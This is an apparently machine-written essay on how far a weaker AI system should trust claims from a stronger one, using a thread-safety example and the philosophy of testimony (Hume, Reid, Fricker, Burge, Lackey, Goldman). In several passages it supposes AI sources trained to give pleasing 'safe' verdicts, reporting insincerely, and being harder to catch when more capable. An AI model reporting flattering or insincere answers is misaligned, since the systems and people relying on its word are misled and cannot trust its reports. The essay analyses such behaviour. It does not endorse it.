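# How much should a weaker AI system trust what a stronger one tells it?

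## What does it mean for one AI system to take another's word?

AI systems increasingly get information from other AI systems. A model that writes code or searches documents will often receive statements it cannot check from more capable models. Philosophers call such a statement testimony, meaning a claim that a source offers as true and a recipient may believe because the source said it. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, counts any act of telling as testimony, spoken or written, and notes that perhaps most of what people know comes from what others tell them. But the theory of testimony was developed for humans, and it is not obvious which parts of it apply when both the speaker and the hearer are machines.

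Suppose a small coding model has to speed up a slow program. The program calls one function for each of two million customer records, one after another, and the obvious fix is to run many copies of the function at once. That works only if the copies don't interfere with each other. If the function adds one to a shared counter, two copies can both read 41 and both write 42, leaving the count one short. Faults like this depend on timing and may show up only once in many thousands of runs, so passing a test is weak evidence that the function is safe. The function also calls a library whose code the small model can't open. The small model asks a larger one, which replies that the function is safe to run in parallel.

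The reply is a claim, so it is true or false whatever anyone does next. If the larger model had written "run it on eight threads", that would have been an instruction, which is neither true nor false. The small model can follow an instruction because the larger model is in charge of the task, without believing anything about the function. It can also believe that the function is safe and still decline to run it, say because the machine is short of memory. In practice, an instruction usually suggests a claim, as an order to use eight threads suggests that the count will come out right. Even so, the larger model's authority over the work bears only on whether to obey it, and the small model still has to judge how likely it is to be right before believing it.

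Suppose a small model asks a larger one whether a function is safe to run in parallel and gets no reply, but finds a log showing that the larger model has run it that way in its own jobs for a month. The log is decent evidence that the function is safe, but the larger model hasn't told the small one anything. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argued that telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because the hearer believes the speaker and not merely the statement. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts hearing that there is beer in the fridge with watching someone get up and walk towards it. The reviewer makes the fair point that the speaker's assurance is still evidence, if of a distinctive sort. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) draws a similar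 distinction between informants and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It is easy to move from relying on evidence to relying on someone's word without noticing. If the larger model pastes its log into a message, the small model has to take its word that the log is genuine and complete.

The larger model might instead give an argument, for example that the function changes only its own local variables, that the library call does the same, and that nothing is therefore shared. The small model can confirm the first step by reading the function, and it can see that the conclusion follows from the two steps. But it has to take the larger model's word for the step about the library, so the conclusion is no better supported than that step. Most arguments between unequal systems are probably like this, with some steps that the weaker system can check and others that it has to accept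 on testimony.

### Strength, sincerity and reliance

In this story, the larger model is the source and the small one is the recipient. Calling the source stronger means only that it is more often right on the kind of question at hand. If the larger model answers 95 per cent of such yes-or-no questions correctly, the small one answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the small model is still right in about one in six of their disagreements.

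Which system is stronger also depends on the kind of question. A larger model may know far more about parallel programming in general, but the small one, with the whole codebase in front of it, is stronger on the question of which other parts of the program touch the counter, because it is more often right about that. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) stresses that models can do impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on closely related ones, and that users may not know when a system has moved from a task it does well to one it doesn't. A general ranking of models is therefore a poor guide to which of two systems is stronger on a particular function in a particular library.

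Strength means competence, the ability to get the answer right. Sincerity is the disposition to report what one believes, and it is less clear what that means for a machine. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists sincerity among the human traits that have no counterpart in AI. Karnatak and colleagues take what they call an instrumental stance, asking whether a system's outputs function as if it had the relevant property and leaving aside whether it really believes anything.

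*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' notion of acceptance, which defines belief by behaviour. A system accepts a proposition if it acts as though it were certain that the proposition is true. If it would act the same way whether the proposition were true or false, its behaviour can't reveal what it believes. This definition lets us judge something like sincerity by what a system does. Suppose a larger model says a function is safe to run in parallel. If it also runs the function in parallel in its own work, it is sincere, though it may be wrong. If it puts a lock around the function in its own code, it is not sincere, or at least it needs to explain the lock.

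The definition of "stronger" doesn't cover sincerity. A test on parallel-programming bugs measures how often a model finds the right answer when it is scored on being right. It doesn't measure what the model reports when another answer would serve it better. That might happen if its training rewarded replies that users liked, since users like to hear that their code is fine. If anything, a more competent model's insincere reports are harder to catch.

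On the recipient's side, deference means adopting the source's view because it is the source's view, and reliance means acting on the claim. Either can occur without the other. The small model might rely on the claim without adopting it, by running the function in parallel while keeping a backup of the count. Or it might adopt the larger model's view and never have occasion to act on it. Reliance is easier to observe, but Karnatak and colleagues point out that observing it doesn't reveal the reason for it, since a user may accept a correct output after weighing the evidence or because the interface encouraged them to accept it.

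Two interventions help to show whether a small model is taking a larger model's word or only responding to the sentence it receives. The first changes the larger model's report from "safe" to "unsafe" and leaves everything else the same. If the small model's behaviour changes, the report influenced it. The second restores the original report but attributes it to a source known to be poor at such questions. If the small model behaves exactly as before, it was responding to the sentence, and the identity of the source made no visible difference.

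### Is model output testimony at all?

Calling the larger model's reply "testimony" takes a side, at least verbally, in a dispute over whether machines can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers to three assumptions: that they lack intentions, that nobody can assess them as rational and responsible agents, and that people can rely on them but can't, strictly speaking, trust them.

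In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) develop the point about responsibility into a full argument. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts something undertakes to defend the claim with reasons and to act consistently with it. They argue that machines cannot make assertions because machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do. They conclude that a machine's output gives no one a reason to believe anything unless a human being vouches for the machine.

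Sparrow and Flenady's central illustration is Brandom's parrot, which squawks "that is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener who knows the parrot's habits can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from an instrument. On this account, though, the listener can't adopt what the parrot said as a premise, because the parrot has committed itself to nothing. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a language model can trace connections between concepts, for instance by reporting that red things are coloured, but they reply that it can't stop at a red light or be held to account for failing to. The first part of that reply is less convincing now that a coding agent that reports a function as unsafe can also put a lock around it. The second part still stands, and Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar verdict on the same basis in *AI assertion*. They argue that a model tuned for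 correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but that it still can't assert, because those who deal with it have no way to sanction it. One might answer that a recipient can stop consulting a bad source, or that a developer can retrain it, but it isn't obvious that this counts as a sanction, since people also throw away broken thermometers.

Several philosophers have proposed that the owner of the larger model could answer for its statements in its place. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether such proxies fill the responsibility gap, because commitments in speech hold between the particular parties to an exchange. The coding case shows the difficulty, since neither company is party to the conversation. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay from the forum LessWrong, argues that whoever asserts something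 should stake some reputation on it and be open to questioning. The essay is mostly a criticism of people who publish a model's text as their own, but an engineer could provide a fair amount of what it requires between two models by keeping a score for each source in each domain and letting the recipient ask follow-up questions.

All this matters less to the customer count than one might expect. Brandom grants that a reliable correlation supports an inference, and the small model needs to infer "probably safe" from the larger model's answer of "safe". Sparrow and Flenady themselves accept that a person of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it work reliably over time, without a full account of how it works. The missing responsibility is a real problem for whoever has to explain the corrupted records to a customer, but it doesn't show that the reply carries no information.

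Other philosophers would rather change the concepts. Freiman proposes the new concept of "AI-testimony" for cases where an AI's output states or implies a proposition, no other human is directly involved in producing it, and the recipient experiences it much as they would human testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible*, accepts that AI can testify and finds the special intermediate category unnecessary. Rico Hauswald, whose proposal Bell summarises, redefines the existing concept of an epistemic authority as anything, human or AI, that indicates the truth strongly enough that one ought to adopt the view it points to.

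Bell objects to both definitions. Freiman's may exclude an essay that a student picked from several chatbot drafts, even though a professor could learn something from it. Hauswald's is too broad, because a tree's rings indicate its age and would therefore make the tree an authority. In practice, the objection to Hauswald seems less damaging than Bell thinks, since the strength of the indication is a large part of what a recipient wants to know. But the tree example does expose a gap, because training may well have shaped a model's reports according to how recipients reacted, whereas tree rings don't depend on who counts them. Anyone who defines authority only as reliable indication has to say whether the indicator would stay reliable under that pressure.

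Bell proposes keeping the existing concepts and modelling AIs as if they were human testifiers, unless a difference that matters to the question is obvious from the outset. The justification is Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science, on which the model and the thing modelled must share observable properties, those properties must produce or ground the feature of interest, and no known difference may break the connection. Track record easily meets these conditions, since it matters for human experts because it bears on whether they are likely to be right, and the same is true for machines.

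This looks like the most useful of the proposals, though its last condition needs more work. Bell lists training data and post-training (the further training that shapes how a finished model responds) among the AI properties with no human analogue, and judges that such differences don't affect the standard ways of choosing between experts. That seems too quick when the choice relies on agreement among sources, since five models that learned from much the same text may agree because they share a mistake. The analogy with human experts needs to be justified separately for each question.

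### When the recipient is a model too

In nearly all of this work the recipient is a person. Freiman's definition specifies a human subject, and Karnatak and colleagues limit their framework to settings where human reasoning is at stake. A person can hear a claim for the first time only once, but when the recipient is a model, a developer can present the claim afresh to each copy. The developer can give a thousand copies of the small model the same function with the report "safe", another thousand the report "unsafe", and a further thousand no report. The share of copies that go parallel in each group will be accurate to within about three percentage points for that function, and the developer can repeat the test across many functions and sources.

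The developer can also retrain the small model, and so can choose how willing it is to defer. Philosophers usually ask what a hearer ought to believe on a given occasion. Here one can also ask which disposition would work best across all the situations the model's copies will meet, including those where the source is mistaken or deceptive. A poor choice can do more harm than one person's credulity, because the same model may be running in ten thousand programs at once. Retraining also makes measurements out of date. A figure for how far the small model defers describes only one version of it, and the larger model can also change while keeping its name.

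A model may also have trouble recalling where its beliefs came from. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training on text preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said what, or the reasons someone later gave for doubting it. Unlike a report that arrives during a task, claims absorbed in training mostly can't be labeled with their source. Many systems also keep no memory of earlier exchanges unless someone builds one, so a record of how often the larger model has been right will probably have to be stored outside the smaller one.

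The coding model can do its job without settling much of the philosophical dispute. Whether the larger model asserts anything, in the full sense that Butlin and Viebahn have in mind, makes no difference to how often it is right when it says "safe". Nor does the coding model need to settle whether either model has beliefs, because acceptance and reliance show up in behaviour (though acceptance is all or nothing, so it captures partial trust poorly). The claim that telling gives a special kind of reason can also stay unresolved, because reliability matters even to some of its defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* record that some of them, including Moran, also require the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have no outstanding reason for doubt. Philosophers do disagree on one question that bears directly on the small model,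 which is whether it needs evidence of the larger model's reliability before it believes the reply, as reductionists hold, or may believe by default until it has a reason not to.

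## Does a recipient need evidence about a source before believing it?

Suppose the coding model asks a system it has never dealt with whether the function is safe to run in parallel, and the system says it is. The coding model has no record of the system's earlier answers and sees nothing wrong with the reply. Reductionists would say it needs evidence about the source before believing the answer, and anti-reductionists would disagree. Both sides were arguing about people, and some of their arguments apply to machines much better than others.

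The reductionist case starts with David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* that we trust reports only because we have usually found them to match the facts. He thought no one could know of a connection between words and events before experience, so he treated reports like any other evidence. Hume believed we would place no confidence in human testimony if experience had not taught us that people have reasonably good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie.

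Those discoveries are about people. No one has shown that a language model feels shame, and its recall of a library's documentation may fail in ways that human memory doesn't. Experience of human witnesses therefore gives the small model rather little evidence about a language model's reliability. It needs experience of models making this kind of claim, since Hume held that trust should depend on how regularly a kind of report has matched a kind of fact.

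Hume also describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, because frost was unlike anything he had experienced and believing in it required very strong testimony. A model whose training ended before a library's latest release is in a similar position when a source reports that the release made an unsafe call safe. But disbelief is less justified for the model than it was for the prince, because the model can take into account that its training stopped on a certain date, and so it should expect reports of things that were not in its training data.

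### Evidence about one speaker

Read strictly, Hume's position seems to require a hearer to establish that testimony in general is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, drops that requirement and defends only the local claim that a hearer can sometimes have enough independent evidence to trust a particular speaker about a particular statement. Knowing that most assertions are true wouldn't settle whether to believe a particular one, because its circumstances may make it doubtful. Someone who is wrong about many things can still be right about what they had for breakfast, and a dependable person can be wrong about a notoriously tricky subject such as parallel programming. Fricker doesn't ask hearers to investigate every stranger, but she does expect them to keep watching for signs that a speaker is unreliable.

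Fricker holds that the hearer needs to know that the speaker is trustworthy in a specific sense. As a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim on an occasion if the claim would be true if they asserted it then. Fricker rejects a weaker condition, that either the speaker doesn't assert the claim or the claim is true, because a hearer who already knew the claim was true would know that this condition held without knowing anything about the speaker.

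A developer could easily build this mistake into an automated recipient by having the small model read each message before scoring the sender's credibility. If the model already leans towards "safe", it may give a high score to any source that says "safe", and then become more confident because a credible source agrees with it, even though the source has contributed nothing. Fricker recommends estimating a speaker's trustworthiness before considering how plausible the statement is, and only then weighing the statement against whatever else the hearer knows. Under this approach, the small model would score the source before reading the message.

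An obvious weakness of Fricker's view is that people may not be very good at monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports an objection from social psychology that humans are poor at telling when testimony is false, along with empirical arguments to the contrary. A weaker model can't read a stronger one's face, but it could notice whether a reply names the right version of the library, or whether the stronger model gives the same answer when the question is rephrased. It is disputed whether such signs predict mistakes in people's testimony, but a developer could test this for a given pair of models by collecting several thousand replies to questions with known answers.

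### Could anyone check enough reports?

C. A. J. Coady objects that no one could gather the evidence reductionism demands. An earlier version of the Stanford entry quotes his examples: many of us have never seen a baby born, and most of us haven't examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations behind our belief that the lights in the sky are enormously distant. To confirm that testimony is generally reliable, a person would have to check a fair sample of such things, and nobody has the time. The checking may also be circular, because if I use Bill's word to confirm Alice's, I need someone else's word to confirm Bill's.

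Fricker accepts that trust in testimony in general can't be justified, but says this doesn't matter because a hearer only ever has to justify believing a particular speaker. Matheson (2004) also thinks the anti-reductionists have won the argument about testimony in general, and that it remains an open question whether a hearer needs evidence about a particular speaker.

For an AI recipient, the shortage of time is much less serious. An engineer can log a thousand of a source's past verdicts alongside what happened when the functions ran. They can also give the source functions in which they have planted a fault, or ask fifty copies of it the same question without showing any copy the others' answers. A human witness can't be copied this way, although agreement among the copies shows only that the source is consistent. Circularity is also less of a problem, because an engineer who planted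 a fault knows where it is without relying on anyone's word, although a test whose answer key was written by another model still relies on that model's word.

The same infeasibility arises for claims that nobody can check. The library's code may be closed, or the question may be whether the function would fail once in ten million runs on a machine that the company hasn't bought yet. A source's record on questions with known answers is then evidence only if the source is about as accurate and as honest on claims that no one can check. The record can't directly confirm that assumption.

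Another difficulty with relying on practice to expose bad sources is that some errors rarely cause noticeable failures. The earlier Stanford entry offers a rough argument for trusting by default: people act on what others tell them, so if most of it were false, their actions would keep failing and they would become warier. This works well for directions to a petrol station, because the driver soon finds out if they are wrong. But if a source wrongly says that a function with a shared counter is safe, the resulting damage may be so rare that the engineer who eventually notices it blames the disk. A source could be wrong about such functions for months without any recipient becoming warier.

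Reductionists also disagree about what counts as independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines reductionism as requiring that a hearer's reasons for trusting a speaker not rest ultimately on testimony. A language model that learned nearly everything from text could hardly meet that condition. Matheson excludes only the speaker's own testimony, which seems more sensible because a third party's test report then counts. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. If the unknown source turns out to be the larger model that a small model was trained on, even Matheson's requirement can be hard to meet, because much of what the small model would use to judge the source is also the source's testimony.

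### A natural tendency to tell the truth

Thomas Reid, in a chapter collected in *The Philosophy of Reid*, argued that trust can't come from experience in the way Hume supposed. If it did, it would grow with experience, so the oldest and shrewdest people would be the most trusting, and children would believe nobody and learn nothing. Instead, children believe everything until they are deceived, and experience then teaches them caution. Reid concluded that trust is innate. He called it the principle of credulity and paired it with a principle of veracity, a natural tendency to tell the truth. He thought even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a temptation to lie but not to tell the truth.

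Reid's observation about children explains where trust comes from, but trust is a good policy only because of his other principle, that people tend to tell the truth. In his account, God implanted both principles and fitted them to each other. When two companies train the source and the recipient separately, no one has matched the recipient's trust to the source's truthfulness. A developer can make a recipient very trusting without making any source more truthful.

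Pretraining and post-training could each give a model something like veracity. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of human text, presumably passes on a good deal of human truthfulness, since most of what people write about, say, sorting algorithms is meant to be true. But a model also predicts text better if it repeats a common misconception wherever a writer would have expressed it. Post-training is more promising because it can reward correct answers directly, but this works only where someone can grade the answers. Where graders can't tell whether an answer is correct, they will reward what looks right to them. The resulting tendency to tell the truth is therefore likely to be strongest on questions that someone could have checked anyway. The small model has the least reason to assume that training made the source truthful on the questions where it most needs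 to take somebody's word.

Reid also points out that no sensible person accepts a man's own word for his honesty, because relying on his word already assumes he is honest. The same applies to AI systems. If the unknown system adds that it is right about such functions 98 per cent of the time, the small model has to take that claim on trust too.

Children also provide a common objection to Fricker's side. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to have evidence that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from what they tell her. Fricker later exempted children who are still developing but kept the requirement for adults. Pretraining looks like a similar stage, because a model acquires its language and most of its information about the world from people's writing before it can take into account who wrote it.

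A model in pretraining only partly resembles a child who believes what it is told. A child who hears that there is milk in the fridge believes it and can go and look. A model in pretraining reads one writer who says the moon landing happened and another who says it was staged, and it learns to predict both. This is closer to learning what people say than to believing them, and the model can't go and check. So the child's case may excuse the unexamined trust through which a model came to understand the question, but it doesn't excuse trusting a stranger's answer in the same way once the model is able to ask about the stranger.

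### Does making sense count in a source's favour?

Tyler Burge's defence of default trust doesn't depend on human nature, so it looks like the most promising basis for extending such trust to machines. Graham (2016) reconstructs it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if it is intelligible to them, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because putting a claim into words takes a system that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons. A rational source will mostly have true beliefs and will correct its errors, so its statements are likely to be true. Graham remarks that the source could as well be a Martian or an intelligent blob.

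Intelligibility seems to be a poor guide to whether a language model should be believed. A system too weak to analyse the function can still write a clear paragraph declaring it safe. Such a system may not be a rational source in Burge's sense, but then the small model can't tell from a message's clarity whether its source is rational.

Burge recognised that a rational being may also have good reason to lie. His answer is that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. Lying partly conflicts with that function, so a hearer may presume that a speaker isn't lying unless something suggests otherwise. Graham objects that although my reason may well have the function of giving me the truth whether I like it or not, it doesn't follow that it has the function of giving you the truth. Asserting something is an action, and people choose their actions to serve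 their goals. This objection applies at least as strongly to a trained model, which may need an accurate picture of the code to do its job, while what it tells others depends on what its developers rewarded.

Graham's other main objection is that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. Rabbits have a mechanism for detecting danger that keeps them alive even though most of its alarms may be false. Models can also work this way, for good reasons. Suppose a developer has trained a source to warn of unsafe functions, and that 50 out of 1,000 functions are unsafe. The source flags all 50, along with 150 that are fine. Only a quarter of its "unsafe" reports are correct, while all of its "safe" reports are. The small model should treat the two kinds of report very differently, but it could not learn this difference from knowing the source's purpose.

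Burge's kind of entitlement may be the wrong goal for a developer. On Graham's reading, a hearer is entitled to a belief if their capacity for understanding and accepting statements is working normally and would be reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions in which it developed. The entitlement survives if conditions change without the hearer noticing, even if the new speaker always lies. A small model that developed its habits on messages from honest users, and now gets messages from strangers' agents, might therefore remain entitled to its beliefs while repeatedly corrupting customer records. This doesn't refute Burge, who was explaining why it can be reasonable to believe what one is told, but a developer needs the model to get accurate results in the conditions it will actually meet.

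Burge also argued that testimony can sometimes justify a belief with no contribution from the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later came to regard this as a large mistake but kept the default entitlement.

### Requirements on both sides

Jennifer Lackey thinks that each camp has left out half of what is needed. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she supports this view partly with a case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which having no reason to doubt a source isn't enough to justify believing it. On your way home you see aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which states that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no particular reason to doubt it, but believing it would be irrational, presumably because you have no idea whether these creatures keep honest diaries or write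 fiction, or whether their words mean what ours do.

Fricker's side has trouble with a more ordinary case, in which a visitor to a new country asks a passer-by for directions. The visitor knows next to nothing about this person but seems justified in following the directions. Lackey's proposal handles both cases. The hearer needs some positive reasons that don't come from testimony, but these need only be strong enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The speaker must also actually be a reliable reporter.

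Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook, and argues that her pupils come to know what she herself doesn't. The teacher's reliability depends on what she says and doesn't require her to believe it, so the example suits AI sources rather well. Another of her examples is Quinn, who is so infatuated with a friend that he would believe anything the friend said, whatever the evidence against it. Lackey denies that Quinn gains knowledge even when the friend knows what he is talking about. A recipient that always accepts a stronger model's claims has the same defect, which a test with a reliable source would never reveal.

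Lackey's view is hard to use as guidance because a hearer usually can't tell whether the speaker has met their half of the conditions. This is less of a problem between models, because the engineer who connects them can test the source beforehand, and the small model then needs only modest reasons of its own. The view is rather vague about how strong those reasons must be. "Not irrational" presumably requires less for a guess at a file's name than for a job that touches two million customer records.

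### First contact with an unknown source

To isolate the problem of trust, philosophers imagine a hearer who knows nothing special about the speaker and has no other witness to consult. The earlier Stanford entry calls this the null setting and notes that familiar examples are hard to find, because even a stranger giving directions soon reveals whether they are local. A message from an unknown system is closer to the null setting than almost any human conversation.

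On Hume's view, the small model should check how often reports of this kind, from systems of this kind, have turned out true, and place no confidence in the reply if it has no experience of them. Fricker would have it look for evidence about this particular source before believing the reply, perhaps by testing the source on a few questions the small model can already answer. Reid and Burge would let it believe the reply straight away. Lackey would require at least a slight reason for trust, which the small model may already have if it can see in its own configuration that an engineer approved this source as an adviser. If two unknown sources disagree, the small model also faces Goldman's problem of choosing between experts.

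How much these positions differ in practice depends on what counts as a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If the small model rereads the function and finds that it changes a global variable, it has evidence that "safe" is false. If instead the reply refers to version 2 of the library when version 3 is installed, the small model learns very little about the function, but it can no longer presume that the source is well informed. Fricker distinguishes in general between evidence that a hearer's presumption is false and circumstances that only cancel the right to presume it. After seeing the wrong version number, the small model should ask again or go back to its own estimate, but it should not conclude that the function is unsafe.

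Hume suggests more defeaters. He is suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. Contradiction and interest are also reasons to suspect an AI source. A single source can contradict itself, for example by answering "safe" on only seven of ten tries. Manner is less useful, because a developer can make a model sound hesitant or certain with one line of instructions. A defeater can also have its own defeater. If the source changed its answer because the small model had since sent it a missing file, the change is no reason for suspicion.

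How hard a recipient should look for reasons to doubt a source is less clear. Under the default rule in the earlier Stanford entry, hearers have no duty to search for objections. The entry compares this rule to a computer that saves a file to the current drive unless told otherwise. Some anti-reductionists ask for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg and Henderson require hearers to be alert to such reasons, called defeaters, in the sense that they would respond if there were any. A developer can test a weaker model for this by planting a wrong version number in the stronger model's reply and seeing whether the weaker model still goes ahead.

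If anything that raises a question about the source cancels the presumption, then default trust permits very little here. Fricker herself calls such a presumption much more limited than the one she attacks. An unknown system already raises a question when it answers something that good programmers often get wrong. The default rule was in any case meant mainly for simple facts that an ordinary speaker can easily know and has little motive to misreport, such as the time or the way to the station. The small model could reasonably accept the unknown system's word on which version of a library is the latest. But the reductionists seem to be right that it needs some evidence about the source before accepting its word on whether the function is safe to run in parallel.

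But the small model needn't have the evidence itself. Graham points out that a principle of default acceptance could be true simply as a matter of fact on a reliabilist theory such as Alvin Goldman's, which judges a way of forming beliefs by how often it yields true ones. Suppose a company runs a pool of advisers in which nine in ten are right 95 per cent of the time and the rest do no better than a coin toss. An adviser picked at random will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If that is good enough for the job, the company can train its small models to trust any adviser in the pool. The justification is the company's measurement, which the small models may never see. The figure holds only while the company controls which advisers are in the pool and which of them answers. If outsiders can add their own systems and know that recipients trust by default, they have a reason to add bad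 ones. Researchers can simulate different norms of trust to explore how quickly this would make default trust unreliable.

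## How can a novice tell which source is the expert?

Suppose the coding model asks two larger models whether the function is safe to run in parallel, and they give opposite answers. Trusting by default doesn't help, because the small model can't accept both. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem. The problem is whether a novice who can't become an expert before deciding can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over the other. The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

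Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them as a test. The small model is only partly a novice in this sense. If it judges 80 per cent of such functions correctly, its opinion is some evidence, and it could rate each source by how often the source agrees with it. But it would then rate a source that shared all its mistakes above one that was always right, because the first would agree with it every time and the second only 80 per cent of the time.

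Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if the novice can't assess its truth, and exoteric if the novice can. For the small model, statements about what the function does to its own variables are exoteric, and statements about what the closed library does are esoteric. Goldman adds that a novice may not understand an esoteric statement, or may understand it but be unable to tell whether it is true. Language models probably face the second difficulty far more often. A small model can accurately paraphrase a claim about a library's memory use without knowing whether it is true, and it would be easy to mistake the paraphrase for a check of the claim.

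Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, because novices can later check some claims that they couldn't check when the expert made them. For example, a novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether one occurs on the day an astronomer predicted.

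### Explanations that the model half follows

Suppose both larger models give reasons for their answers. One says the library keeps a separate cache for each thread, and the other says all threads share one cache. The small model can't check either premise. Goldman points out that even a novice who knows which premises are true may not be able to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. For example, a shared cache is harmless if nothing writes to it, but the small model might not think to ask whether anything does.

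Goldman believes the novice can still learn something from how two experts debate. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate is substantial evidence of expertise. A quack may raise and answer objections as well as a real expert, and it takes expertise to judge whether the objections are any good.

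Grundmann's doubts seem even better founded for models. A language model can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection in seconds, so one side will rarely leave the other without an answer, which was Goldman's main sign of superior knowledge. How quickly a model replies depends largely on the hardware. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which examines how people judge financial advice from AI, warns against treating a professional style as evidence of expertise. It suggests showing where advice comes from separately from the advice, so that users can inspect its origin. In the coding case, each source could cite the page of the library's documentation that describes the cache.

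The small model can do better by checking the exoteric steps. If a source says the function changes no global variables, but the small model can see that it changes one, the small model has reason to doubt what the source says about the library too. Getting the exoteric steps right is weaker evidence in a source's favour, because a source can describe the function correctly and still be guessing about the cache.

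### Scores, documentation and interests

Goldman treats academic degrees and professional accreditation as appraisals by other experts, who certify that a person has mastered the methods and facts the certifiers accept. A model's closest equivalent is a benchmark score. Both can become outdated. Grundmann mentions renowned scientists who took up crackpot theories late in their careers, and a model's score no longer applies once its developer replaces the model.

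Even a current score may have little to do with the question at hand. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that academic benchmarks tend to measure narrow things, such as how often a model refuses a request, rather than whether its output deserves trust. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, audited its own key and flagged 5.5 per cent of the items as possible errors. With that many possible errors, a two-point gap between two good models might mean very little.

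Documentation has a different weakness, because a novice has to trust whoever wrote it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) proposes a form for rating AI systems on several aspects of trustworthiness, and uses ChatGPT answering questions about nuclear science as an example. ChatGPT gets the lowest level for transparency and its best rating, level 3, for usability, but good usability is no evidence that its answers are right. An expert familiar with the system, who will often work for the company that sells it, has to fill in the form, so a small model that reads it is relying on that expert's testimony.

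Goldman asks whether a source has interests that might bias it. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knows nothing about cancer can find out who paid for a study. Such evidence mostly helps a novice decide whom to doubt rather than identify the expert, because, as Grundmann notes, many honest and impartial people aren't experts.

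A model's closest equivalent to a financial interest is whatever its training rewarded. If one of the larger models comes from the company that sells the library, the small model should give somewhat less weight to its verdict of "safe" and more to a verdict of "unsafe". But training incentives are harder to discover than funding. A developer may not publish what it rewarded, and may not know what behaviour the rewards produced. Goldman also worries about biases that affect a whole field, which a novice can't detect by comparing its members. If most developers rewarded pleasing answers, most models might lean towards "safe", and the small model couldn't detect that bias by comparing their answers.

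### When does a second opinion count?

The small model could also ask more models the same question and count their answers. Goldman objects to counting with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they share his opinions, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

Goldman makes this precise with probabilities. Suppose model A has said "safe" and model B then says "safe" too. B's agreement supports the claim only if

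P(B says "safe" | A says "safe" and the function is safe) > P(B says "safe" | A says "safe" and the function is unsafe).

If B is as likely to agree with A when A is wrong as when A is right, its agreement adds no evidence that A is right. Goldman calls B a non-discriminating reflector of A in this case, even if B sometimes disagrees with A.

If A reviews 72 functions, half of them safe, and judges five in six correctly in each half, it will label about 30 safe functions and 6 unsafe ones "safe". A function with that label therefore has a 30 in 36 chance, or 83 per cent, of being safe. How much B's agreement adds depends on how B answers for those 36 functions.

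| How B behaves | B agrees when A is right (of 30) | B agrees when A is wrong (of 6) | Chance the function is safe if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats A | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| Agrees two times in three, whether A is right or wrong | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Shares some of A's mistakes | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Makes its mistakes independently of A | 25 | 1 | 96% |

The figures for the pure copy and the independent source match those Barnett works out in *Belief Dependence* for students taking a logic exam. In the row where B shares some of A's mistakes, B can still be right five times in six overall, so a novice couldn't tell from B's accuracy that its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent model's.

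Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent without anyone copying. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts. The method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all say a chicken is male, the chance that it is male is still 90 per cent, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted that they would agree. Two models that never exchanged a message can also have dependent opinions if they learned the same misconception from the same text.

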